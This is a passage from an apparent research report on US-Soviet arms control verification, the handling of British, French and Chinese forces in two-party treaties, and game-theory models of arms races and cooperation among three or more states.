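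The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) describes how inspectors first checked each side's declared inventory, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also return to declared sites at short notice, initially up to 20 times a year. General Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, describes leading an American team to the Kapustin Yar test range in August 1988 to see one of the first Soviet missiles destroyed. American teams carried out 114 inspections in the first 60 days and Soviet teams 31, according to an official history at the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans carried out more because the Soviet Union had more sites to visit. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

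### From assumed warheads to counted ones

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, extended inspections to long-range weapons. It still counted warheads indirectly, by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by an agreed number of warheads per missile. According to the arms control centre at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, Russia's heavy missiles counted as ten warheads each in 1997, though some carried only one. Bombers without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead each, although they could carry many bombs. The totals were therefore inaccurate, but both governments could calculate them from the same rules.

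By 2010 each side had removed warheads from many of its missiles, so counting an assumed number of warheads per missile had become too misleading. New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, but still counted every bomber as one warhead. American teams inspected Russian missile bases to check the counts.

1. Every six months, Russia sent the United States a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Further notices kept the list current, for example when a bomber spent more than 24 hours outside the country.
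2. The United States announced an inspection at least 32 hours before its team landed in Russia, without naming the site.
3. After landing, the team leader chose a base. Russia then had to stop moving missiles in or out of it and take the inspectors there.
4. Russian officers told the team how many warheads each missile at the base was carrying, and the inspectors picked one missile.
5. The hosts exposed the front of the missile with covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes. If the hosts declared one of the objects non-nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.
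6. The two sides signed a written report. Any disagreement that they could not settle on the spot went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

A single missile was a small sample, but Russian officers could not know in advance which one the Americans would choose. If Russia had put too many warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it had overloaded only one in twenty, the chance would have been about 40 per cent. Inspectors were therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating, which suited a treaty between two countries with more than a thousand deployed warheads each.

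New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one new inspection could cover what had previously taken two, and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect. Each side carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

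By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications, nearly six a day, and carried out 328 inspections. Inspections had stopped in March 2020, and nine full years at the maximum rate would have produced 324, so the parties had evidently used almost every inspection they were allowed.

### Krasnoyarsk, the 9M729 and the end of the ABM Treaty

In 1983 American satellites spotted a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory, which the ABM Treaty forbade for an early-warning radar. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking objects in space. The Standing Consultative Commission could not settle the matter, because the answer depended on how the Soviet Union intended to use the radar. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted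 that the radar was a violation, and the Soviet Union took it down. Satellites had found the violation before the radar could operate, but it took six years and a change of leadership for the Soviet Union to admit and correct it.

The ABM Treaty ended without any accusation of cheating. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia replied the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The treaty had prevented the United States from building the defences Bush wanted against countries such as North Korea and Iran. This is the period's clearest case of a two-party limit ending because of countries outside it.

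The INF dispute was about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence believed that Russia was secretly developing it by the mid-2000s. Russia first tested the missile to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of the forbidden range.

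The United States first raised the matter in 2013 and formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014. Russia denied that any such missile existed. After American officials published the missile's name in 2017, Russia denied that it could fly far enough to violate the treaty. Meetings of the Special Verification Commission in 2016 and 2017 made no progress. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missile, and left the treaty that August. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such weapons.

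Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the INF, START I or New START verification systems, and reports that they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Successful cheating, however, would not be known. National intelligence found Russia's 9M729 missile without help from inspectors. INF inspections had ended in 2001, after 13 years, and American officials say the 9M729 programme began a few years later. Continued visits to declared sites might not have revealed the new missile, but they would at least have made it harder to produce at Votkinsk.

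### What having two parties made easier

Each government disclosed secrets to one rival and received similar information in return. If either thought the exchange was unfair, it knew the other was responsible. Inspections worked the same way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rose Gottemoeller, the American official in charge, told reporters in 2012 that when Russia announced a visit, the United States would announce one about a day later. The two sides matched each other's visits although no schedule required it.

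Each side could also punish a violation by copying it. When Russia stopped accepting inspections and sending notifications under New START, the United States withheld the same things (U.S. State Department, 2023). With only two parties, such a response harms no party that has kept the agreement. Among three, a government that stopped publishing data to punish one partner would also deprive the other of it, unless it exchanged data with each separately. A penalty that is easy to impose may still fail. In 2017 the United States began work on its own intermediate-range missile and promised to stop if Russia complied with the INF Treaty, but Russia did not comply.

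The standing commissions, in which two delegations met privately and took no votes, were well suited to technical problems. Under New START, Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some submarine tubes and bombers to non-nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* describes continuing discussions in the commission. The United States replied that the rules did not require conversions to be irreversible, and it held exhibitions of the converted weapons for Russian inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Russia was not satisfied, but the treaty continued.

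The Soviet collapse showed how much the design depended on having two parties. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a website on the Russian arsenal, explains that under START I, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine all acquired the right to inspect American sites and had to agree among themselves who would go. For the INF Treaty, American officials had to negotiate new points of entry, communication links and a division of costs. These changes were manageable, partly because Russia carried out most of the inspections.

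Equality was also easier to define between two parties, though it still took work. The 1972 ceilings were unequal, so the US Congress asked that future treaties give the United States no less than the Soviet Union, and SALT II set the same total for both. Because most Soviet warheads were on land and most American ones were at sea, the treaty let each side choose its own mix below the total, within limits on multiple-warhead missiles. A third country would have needed its own ratio to each of the other two. American and Soviet negotiators avoided that problem by leaving out British, French and Chinese weapons, which repeatedly annoyed Moscow.

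### Whether trust did the work

Verification and the number of parties may have mattered less than they appear to, and the two countries may have signed treaties when they trusted each other or when the Cold War was easing. Several of the dates support this. The Senate shelved SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the INF Treaty followed Gorbachev's rise to power. Coe and Vaynman disagree. They argue that a state does not need to trust its rival if it can detect cheating in time to respond, and that agreements fail when the necessary monitoring would reveal too much.

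The same two states went for long periods without agreeing, which helps to test both views. In 1972 relations were improving, but the two governments were far from trusting each other. Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using, less than three weeks before he signed in Moscow. Relations were at their best between 1992 and 2002, when the two presidents met often and Russia was taking American money to secure its weapons. That decade produced only START II, which never took effect, and the Moscow Treaty. Good relations were clearly not enough, and they may have made the two governments less careful about the Moscow Treaty, for which they were content to rely on START I's inspections. Those inspections stopped for more than a year when START I expired in December 2009.

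The monitoring explanation is also incomplete. Better technology made it safer to accept inspectors in 1987, but Soviet leaders still had to make a political judgement that hiding their army's weaknesses was not worth an arms race. Falling tension probably mattered more for the INF Treaty than for SALT I, which did not require access to factories. Once inspectors were in place, their presence created some trust. The Moscow Times (2012) reports lasting friendships and at least half a dozen marriages among those who worked at Votkinsk.

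The number of parties cannot explain the gaps between agreements, because there were two both when the talks failed in 1983 and when they succeeded in 1987. Having only two parties made agreements simpler to write and run, but it did not make the governments want them, or keep the United States in the ABM Treaty once it became more worried about North Korea than about Russia.

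## 1969–1987: British, French and Chinese weapons in two-party talks

In 1969 the Soviet Union had four nuclear-armed rivals, while the United States had two. Even if Washington and Moscow agreed on equal forces, the Soviet Union would still be outnumbered once British, French and Chinese weapons were counted. These were third-country forces, meaning weapons that one party to a two-party agreement has to take into account even though they belong to states outside it. Soviet negotiators asked for compensation for them, on and off, from 1969 to 1986, but no treaty granted it.

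### Nine submarines

The dispute began over the definition of a strategic weapon. The Soviet delegation to SALT I wanted to count as strategic any weapon that could reach the other superpower's territory, according to *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School (Schroeder, 1987). That would have included British and French missiles and American aircraft in Europe, but not Soviet missiles that could reach only Paris or London. At first the Soviet delegation seemed more worried about China, and wanted a joint American-Soviet response to "provocative attacks" by third countries. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied that third-country forces were outside the scope of the talks.

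On 17 May 1972, nine days before the Interim Agreement was signed, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, stated for the record that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launch tubes. The Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) includes his statement. The United States had 41 of these submarines and 656 of the tubes, leaving nine submarines and 144 tubes for Britain and France. Semenov said that if the allies built more than they already had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would have the right to add submarines too. Smith, his American counterpart, rejected this reasoning a week later, and both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing.

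The ceilings allowed both governments to sign anyway. The Soviet Union could have 62 modern submarines with 950 tubes, and the United States 44 with 710. The gap of 18 submarines and 240 tubes was larger than the whole allied fleet, so Soviet officials could regard it as compensation. American officials could explain it by the pace of Soviet construction and the American lead in warheads and bombers. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said "It makes no difference to us how you arrived at 62" in an argument with a Soviet deputy minister over how Moscow had calculated its figures (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*).

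Analysts still disagree about whether the gap was a tacit concession. Schroeder cites the analyst Eric Grove, who thought it was partly meant to meet Soviet concerns about the allies, but she points out that the agreement never mentions British or French weapons. The ambiguity was probably useful to both sides, but it was hard to repeat because Congress then insisted on equal ceilings.

In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a combined ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, and Brezhnev dropped for the time being the Soviet claim to compensation for British and French weapons. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025), a report from the PIR Center in Moscow, recounts that Kissinger had privately admitted to Ford that British and French submarine missiles were "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them". Soviet officials later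 said that they had kept their heavy missiles as compensation, but Kissinger told reporters that there had been none.

When Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979, he said the next round of talks would have to include other nuclear powers. President Carter then offered to answer for Britain and France if Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, would answer for China. According to Carter's memoirs, Gromyko threw up his hands in mock horror. Carter was joking, but neither superpower could commit the other nuclear powers. The Soviet Union had been on hostile terms with China since the early 1960s and had even less influence over it than the United States had over France.

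### Matching the SS-20 to British and French missiles

The talks on intermediate-range missiles made the disagreement much harder to avoid. The United States wanted neither side to have these missiles, while the Soviet Union wanted no American ones in Europe but enough of its own to match the British and French forces.

The first Soviet proposal would have limited each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, with NATO counting as one side. The Soviets counted 255 already in British and French hands, so the United States could have had only 45. Later offers directly tied the number of SS-20s facing Europe to British and French forces. In the table, the first offer comes from Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, and the others come from *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a staff paper by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

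| Date | SS-20s the Soviet Union would keep facing Europe | British and French forces, by Soviet count |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | About 162, down from 250 | 162 missiles |
| October 1983 | About 140, with 420 warheads | About 420 warheads |
| September 1985 | About 178, with 534 warheads | 178 missiles with 530 warheads |

The Soviet figure fell when Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, switched from counting missiles to counting warheads, because each SS-20 carried three and many of the allied missiles carried fewer. It then rose because France was modernising its forces. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that France had recently deployed a submarine able to carry 96 warheads, which would account for most of the increase. Britain planned to go from 128 submarine warheads to 512 in the 1990s. Under a warhead-for-warhead rule, the extra 384 would have entitled the Soviet Union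 to another 128 SS-20s, so a limit between two parties would have depended on what a third decided to build.

The day after Andropov's offer of December 1982, a Labour member of the British parliament, Frank Allaun, asked the foreign secretary what was wrong with it (Hansard (1982)). The British and French governments objected that their forces were small and still being modernised, and that a limit might freeze them at a level too low to survive a Soviet attack and strike back. Britain also depended on American missiles, and Zubenko notes that the Soviet Union wanted the United States to stop helping its allies' nuclear programmes.

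France objected to the procedure as well. President François Mitterrand said two foreign countries would be deciding on French submarines while leaving their own out of the discussion. He called the Soviet demand very old and said "I will remain deaf", according to Time's *Diplomacy*. France would consider joining arms talks only if the superpowers first made drastic cuts, limited their missile defences, and dealt with the imbalance in conventional and chemical weapons.

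The United States had a further reason to refuse. NATO had decided in 1979 that an agreement should give the two superpowers equal rights and no compensation for allied forces. Under the Soviet offers, West Germany would have faced well over a hundred SS-20s with no American equivalent. British and French weapons were a poor substitute, since France in particular promised nuclear retaliation only for an attack on its own soil. The Soviet complaint was still reasonable, because a British warhead would do as much damage to Moscow as an American one.

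Negotiators tried to find another formula that each side could interpret in its own way. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed allowing each side 75 launchers in Europe during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Only the Soviet launchers would have fired ballistic missiles, which Moscow could have privately treated as compensation for the British and French forces. Both governments rejected the idea. In November 1983 the two men discussed equal cuts of 572 warheads, which would have cancelled the American deployment and left British and French forces for later talks. Each man later said the other had proposed it. The Soviet delegation walked out of the negotiations within days.

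### How Gorbachev dropped the demand

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the claim in stages. In Paris in October 1985 he offered Britain and France separate talks and accepted that nobody could negotiate about French forces without France. A week later his negotiators in Geneva were again demanding that the Soviet Union be allowed SS-20s to match British and French forces.

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe, as a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. For the first time, the Soviet Union did not ask to keep any SS-20s there as compensation for British and French weapons. Instead, it wanted Britain and France to promise not to build up their forces, and the United States to stop supplying missiles to other countries, which would have blocked Britain's purchase of Trident submarine missiles. In May, Soviet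 negotiators said that Moscow would not ratify a treaty without the British and French promise.

By late September the Soviets had dropped that condition and no longer objected to Trident. When Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October, he left British and French weapons out of his proposal. He then made any agreement depend on limits to Reagan's missile-defence programme, a condition he lifted only on 28 February 1987. Two days later Marshal Sergei Akhromeev made clear that the Soviet Union had only postponed its claim, saying that London and Paris would eventually have to join the disarmament process.

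In April 1987, very late in the talks, Soviet negotiators asked for the first time to include the American warheads for West Germany's own Pershing IA missiles. The United States refused to put an ally's weapons in a two-party treaty. On 26 August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, announced that his government would dismantle the missiles once the United States and the Soviet Union had dismantled theirs. Moscow got the result it wanted without West Germany joining the treaty. A separate national promise of this kind is an easy way to deal with an outsider, but it worked here because West Germany, unlike Britain and France, was willing to give up the weapons.

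### Soviet missiles in Asia

China took no part in these talks, but it was within range of the SS-20s based in the eastern Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had 117 of these missiles in Asia by October 1983, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. Soviet negotiators said the missiles in Asia were there to counter American ships and aircraft, and wanted to limit only those facing Europe. The United States insisted on a worldwide limit because Soviet crews could drive the missiles back west in a crisis, and because a European limit would have let Moscow move missiles east and threaten America's allies in Asia.

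In May 1985, Gorbachev offered to stop adding missiles in Asia once a European agreement took effect, provided that there were "no significant changes in the strategic situation" there. A Chinese buildup could presumably have counted as such a change, and Moscow would have decided whether it did. The offer therefore had the same weakness as the European formulas, because the actions of a country that had not signed could change the limit.

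At Reykjavik the two leaders provisionally agreed on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union would keep its 100 in Asia, on 33 SS-20s, and the United States would keep its 100 on American territory. Washington wanted the right to base its missiles in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory, and Moscow objected. American officials also pointed out that a ceiling on mobile missiles would be harder to verify than a complete ban.

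Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on mid-range missiles on 22 July 1987, in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* reports that he had opposed the idea at Reykjavik. By accepting it, the Soviet Union gave up every SS-20 within range of China and received nothing from China in return.

### How small the outsiders were

Moscow could accept this because the British, French and Chinese arsenals were so small. The world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The Soviets had counted 530 on British and French missiles the previous year. China had far fewer than the 620 it has in 2026, but even with 620, the three countries together would have had only 1,150. The United States and the Soviet Union would have had the remaining 69,000 or so, about 60 for every warhead held by the other three.

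The answer changes with the comparison, however.

| British and French forces, by Soviet count | Compared with | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 530 warheads, 1985 | About 70,300 warheads worldwide, 1986 | Under 1% |
| 144 submarine tubes, 1972 | 2,358 Soviet silos and submarine tubes permitted by SALT I | 6% |
| 530 warheads, 1985 | 729 warheads on the 243 SS-20s facing Europe, 1985 | 73% |

Moscow pressed its demand hardest in the intermediate-range talks, where British and French forces looked largest. It could still drop it because a ban on SS-20s did not limit its thousands of long-range warheads, many of which it could aim at Britain, France or China instead.

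Judging by the record, two parties can leave others out of an agreement as long as the others' forces are too small to change the balance between them. Those forces should be compared with everything the two parties would have left, including weapons the agreement does not cover. Outsiders can become too large to leave out if they build more or if the parties cut deeply. Britain and France have about 400 deployed warheads in 2026, roughly a quarter of New START's limit of 1,550, which helps to explain why Russia now wants them included.

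### Alliance politics and Gorbachev's aims

Soviet leaders may have cared less about the size of the British and French missile forces than about dividing NATO. Zubenko thinks that Moscow probably used the issue as leverage, and observes that it became less vocal in SALT II once the dispute over its Backfire bomber was settled. In 1985 arms control specialists told the Los Angeles Times that the offer of separate talks might be an attempt to widen divisions in the alliance. The US arms control agency's staff paper credits American persistence and allied solidarity for the eventual Soviet retreat, though an official American history is likely to favor that explanation.

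Alliance politics explains why Washington refused to bargain over its allies' weapons and why Moscow kept asking, but not why Moscow could safely accept the refusal. If Britain and France had had thousands of warheads, Moscow would have had to take them into account even if NATO had been completely united.

Gorbachev's aims are a more serious rival explanation. He told The Moscow Times that the SS-20 deployment had been a mistake, because it had brought American Pershing II missiles within five minutes of Moscow, "like holding a gun to our head". Removing those missiles mattered more to him than matching Britain and France. He also wanted to surprise Reagan with bold offers. Before Reykjavik, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recommended leaving British and French forces aside, according to an account published by Hoover Press.

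The timing supports this explanation. Between 1983 and 1985 the British and French forces grew, by Moscow's count, from about 420 warheads to 530, and both countries planned further increases. Size alone should have made the Soviet demand stronger, but the demand faded within two years of Gorbachev taking office. When Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, reminded the Politburo of the French and British missiles in February 1987, Gorbachev replied, "There will be no war with Britain or France", according to a record published by the National Security Archive.

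Small arsenals therefore made it possible to leave Britain, France and China out, but Soviet leaders still had to accept the risk. Andropov had refused to, although he faced fewer British and French warheads than Gorbachev did. How large a third country's arsenal can grow before it blocks an agreement depends partly on how likely the two parties think it is to be used against them.

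## What theory and experiments say about adding players

Nobody can know whether Gorbachev would still have dropped the demand to match British and French missiles if those arsenals had been ten times larger, or if there had been five such countries. In a mathematical model or laboratory experiment, researchers can change the number of players and hold everything else fixed. But they must represent governments with a few equations or a room of volunteers, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

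### Agreeing, catching cheats and punishing them

Much of this work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two rivals deciding whether to build more missiles may be in this position. Both will build if they face the choice only once, but if they expect to face it repeatedly, each can copy the other's last move, a strategy called tit for tat, and the prospect of retaliation can keep both restrained.

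The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that this kind of cooperation gets harder as the number of players rises, partly because negotiation gets harder. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had only each other to satisfy. In 1914, governments had to work out which countries mattered, what each wanted and what all of them would accept. The comparison is weak evidence, because fear of nuclear weapons also pushed the leaders of 1962 to compromise.

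A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cannot be relied on to keep its side of the bargain. Such a government may care little about the future, be too weak at home to carry out a policy, or mistake a rival's cooperation for cheating. If each government independently had a 90 per cent chance of being reliable, the chance that all of them were reliable would be 81 per cent for two governments and 59 per cent for five.

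Oye's most important point is that retaliation between two players hurts only the cheat, but with more players it can also hurt those who cooperated. In his example of 20 prisoners, any one could convict all the others by confessing. A prisoner who retaliated against one defector would also harm the other 18, who might then defect too. The alliances of 1914 had a similar effect, since retaliating against one member amounted to retaliating against all.

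In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the closing essay of the same journal issue, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane added that someone must also want to punish a violator. Retaliation burdens the state that carries it out, so each of several injured states may hope that another will do it. The United States could not leave the response to another country when Russia stopped sending data under New START, because no other country was in the treaty.

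If every party monitors every other, the number of monitoring relations grows faster than the number of parties. Two parties have 2 relations, three have 6, five have 20, and n have n(n − 1). New START's quota of 18 inspections a year in each direction comes to 36 between two states. Applied to every pair, it would come to 108 among three states and 360 among five. A shared inspectorate would need only one relation with each member, but every member would have to trust it.

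Oye thought that institutions could solve some of these problems. His example was the committee through which NATO countries and Japan controlled exports to the Soviet Union. It kept a list of forbidden goods, so no member had to guess whether another's sale was a violation. But setting up such a body requires much of the cooperation it is supposed to produce.

Governments can also leave some players out. This usually reduces the gains, and outsiders harmed by the arrangement may try to undermine it. Whether it is possible depends on how much damage one outsider can do. Oye observes that a country can offer a trade deal to a single partner, but a single outside supplier can defeat an embargo on a critical technology. Britain and France had too few missiles to defeat the American-Soviet limits.

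### Arms races among three or more

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his best-known model, a state adds weapons in response to its rivals' weapons, holds back as its own arsenal becomes a burden, and has some ambitions or grievances that would lead it to arm anyway. For each state:

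change in own arms = k × (rivals' total arms) − a × (own arms) + g

Here k is the strength of the reaction to rivals, a is restraint (Richardson called it fatigue) and g is grievance. Suppose n identical states are each hostile to all the others. If all have the same arsenal, each faces n − 1 arsenals of that size, so the race settles down only if a is greater than (n − 1)k. *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) sets out a more general condition that also covers unequal states. Roughly, each country's restraint has to outweigh the reactions its weapons provoke in all the others.

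If restraint and grievance both equal 1 and k, the strength of a state's reaction to each rival's arms, equals 0.6, two states settle at 2.5 units of arms each. If a third identical state joins, each state's total reaction to its rivals is 1.2 times the common level of arms. This exceeds its restraint, so all three arsenals grow without limit, even though no government has become more hostile or ambitious. If k is only 0.4, three states do settle, but at 5 units each, compared with 1.67 for two.

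The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that an arms race among several states can be unstable even when every pair of them would be stable alone. A government that tested each of its rivalries separately would therefore miss the instability.

Alliances change the result because Richardson assumed that allies stop reacting to each other's weapons. Šiljak proved that, on this assumption, forming an alliance can never destabilise a stable race and will probably lower the level of arms. In the example with k at 0.6, an alliance between two of the three states is enough to stop the runaway race. The lone state settles at about 7.9 units and the allies at about 5.7 each, still far above the 2.5 units that each of two states would hold. But if the alliance alarmed the lone state enough to raise its reaction to each ally from 0.6 to more than 0.83,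 the race would run away again. In the model, the risk of a runaway race therefore depends on hostile relationships rather than the number of states. By that measure, Britain and France added much less to the American arms problem than to the Soviet one.

These equations are a poor basis for forecasts. Richardson said they describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He supported them with data on military spending from 1908 to 1914, but he treated the European powers as two coalitions, so the data could not test the effect of a third side. Spending can also grow steadily for reasons inside each country, such as pressure from arms manufacturers. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited statistical evidence for stable reactions of the kind the equations describe. India and Pakistan appeared to show such reactions between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have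 broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

A simpler calculation needs no assumptions about how states react. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. One country can have such a policy, but two cannot. Suppose that states A and B each want at least as many weapons as their two rivals together:

A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C

Suppose two countries with arsenals A and B each want to match the combined arsenals of the other and a third country, whose arsenal is C. This requires A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C. Adding these inequalities gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which is possible only if C is zero. The United States, Russia and China have about 3,700, 4,400 and 620 usable warheads, respectively. To match both rivals, the United States would need 5,020. Russia would then need 5,640 to match the United States and China, and the United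 States would need 6,260 to catch up again. Each new target is 620 warheads higher than the last, even if China never builds another.

The Soviet demand for compensation was a claim of this kind, and an American demand for a force large enough to fight Russia and China together would be another. The arithmetic allows a three-way treaty unless two members each insist on matching the combined arsenals of the others. Three equal arsenals are possible, but each state would have half as many weapons as its two rivals combined, and it would have to believe either that they would not act together or that half was enough to deter them.

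### Whether another member makes restraint more worthwhile

States in Richardson's model react without calculating, while states in a repeated prisoner's dilemma compare what they would gain by cheating now with what they would lose later. Suppose restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 1 unit per round, and each act of restraint produces r units of benefit, shared equally among all n states. If every state holds back, each gets r − 1 per round. A state that cheats while the others hold back gets r(n − 1)/n in that round. If the others then give up restraint for good, it gets nothing afterwards.

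Whether cheating pays depends on patience, meaning the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. Restraint is worthwhile if patience is at least

(n − r) / (r(n − 1))

With r at 1.6, the required patience rises from 0.25 for two states to 0.44 for three. Each state's restraint produces the same total benefit, but three states share it instead of two, so each gets back less of what its own restraint produces.

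The benefit need not be something that states divide up. When one country stops testing bombs in the atmosphere, the air becomes cleaner for everyone, however many countries there are. Suppose instead that each act of restraint gives every state a fixed benefit m, still at a cost of 1 to the state that holds back. The required patience is now

(1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

With m at 0.8, the two-state game is the same as before, but a third state makes cooperation easier.

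| Number of states | Patience needed if a total benefit of 1.6 is shared | Patience needed if every state gains 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Adding players therefore does not always make cooperation harder, even in a dilemma. In the second case, each new member benefits all the others, so a cheat has more to lose. Nuclear restraint probably combines the two cases. A lower risk of nuclear war benefits every country, but one state's missile cuts are worth most to the countries those missiles could hit. The same question about who benefits arises in models of AI races.

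Both columns assume that the other states notice cheating after one round. If they took three rounds, the cheat would enjoy its advantage for longer, and the required patience would be the cube root of the figure in the table, which is 0.63 for two states and either 0.76 or 0.5 for three. A delay in detection can therefore easily cancel the advantage of having another member. If adding a third state slowed detection from one round to three, perhaps because the parties had to agree on what the evidence meant, the required patience would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 even in the favourable case.

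The calculation also assumes that everyone abandons restraint after one state cheats, but with three players this threat is hard to believe. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, uses a rule that a group of states gains by cooperating alone if it has more than n/r members. For three states and r at 1.6, n/r is 1.875, so two states are enough. They would each gain only 0.07 by continuing without the third, but they would gain nothing if they also abandoned restraint. The third would get 1.07, compared with 0.6 when all three hold back, so it could cheat and expect the others to continue. Much the same happened with the 1963 test ban, when France and China tested in the atmosphere while the signatories stayed in the treaty.

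Zagare proposes a solution based on a result by the political scientist Norman Schofield. If the cooperating pair can transfer some of its gains, it can give the third state enough to make it join and still be better off. In the example, the three states would gain 1.8 units in total if they all held back, compared with 1.2 if only two did. The pair could give the newcomer 1.2 of the 1.8, more than it got by cheating, and keep 0.3 each.

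He illustrates this with the naval conferences between the world wars. At Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain quickly united behind a 5:5:3 ratio for their own and Japan's battleships. Japan wanted 10:10:7, but accepted the lower figure after the other two let it scrap an older battleship in place of a new one, the *Mutsu*, and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. At Geneva in 1927, the United States and Britain could not agree on what parity in cruisers meant, so no coalition formed and the talks failed. The two countries settled that dispute in 1929, and Japan accepted limits on smaller ships the following year. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving, and the treaties expired two years later.

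Rival powers lived with unequal limits on battleships for more than a decade, partly because battleships were so hard to hide that, according to Coe and Vaynman, governments could check the limits through ordinary espionage. Britain could also accept a ratio of 5 against a combined 8 for the United States and Japan, but only because it did not expect to fight the Americans. Zagare calls the conditions for ending a many-sided arms race "generally quite restrictive", and thinks an agreement among the United States, Russia and China would be possible but difficult.

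Patience can also make an agreement harder to reach. A government that cares about the future has more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for longer. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* argues that this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than fear of cheating does. The Washington and Geneva conferences fit his argument reasonably well, because both depended on settling ratios and definitions. Five parties have more to hold out over than two, because they have four ratios to settle instead of one.

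### Relative gains and shifting coalitions

Governments may care less about how much they gain than about whether a rival gains more. This problem of relative gains appears to make arms control very hard, because any difference in the terms leaves one side feeling that it has lost. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that the problem is serious between two states but argues that it weakens as the number of states grows.

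Adding a rival can make a state more willing to accept a deal. Suppose a deal would give state A 2 units and state B 3, and A cares only about how its gain compares with its rivals' average gain. If B is the only rival, A falls behind by 1 and refuses. If there is a third rival, C, which gets nothing from the deal, the rivals' average gain is 1.5, so A comes out ahead by 0.5 and accepts. Refusing would keep A from falling behind B, but it would also keep A from moving ahead of C.

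The argument weakens the case that more players are always worse, but it gives less reason for optimism about an agreement that includes everyone. In the example, A signs because C is left out, which gives C good reason to object. A must also regard B and C as separate rivals. If they were close allies, A might worry about their combined gain of 3, and the problem would return. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes the result on other grounds, arguing that it depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions.

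Coalitions create a further difficulty. In the standard theory of bargaining between two states, war destroys something of value, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that three states may have no such settlement. In one simple case, three states are dividing 100 units, and any two of them can attack the third together and take 90, with the other 10 lost in the fighting. A settlement prevents this only if every pair receives at least 90, so the three pairs' shares must add up to at least 270. But each state belongs to two pairs, so those shares always add up to 200, and some pair would do better by fighting however the units are divided.

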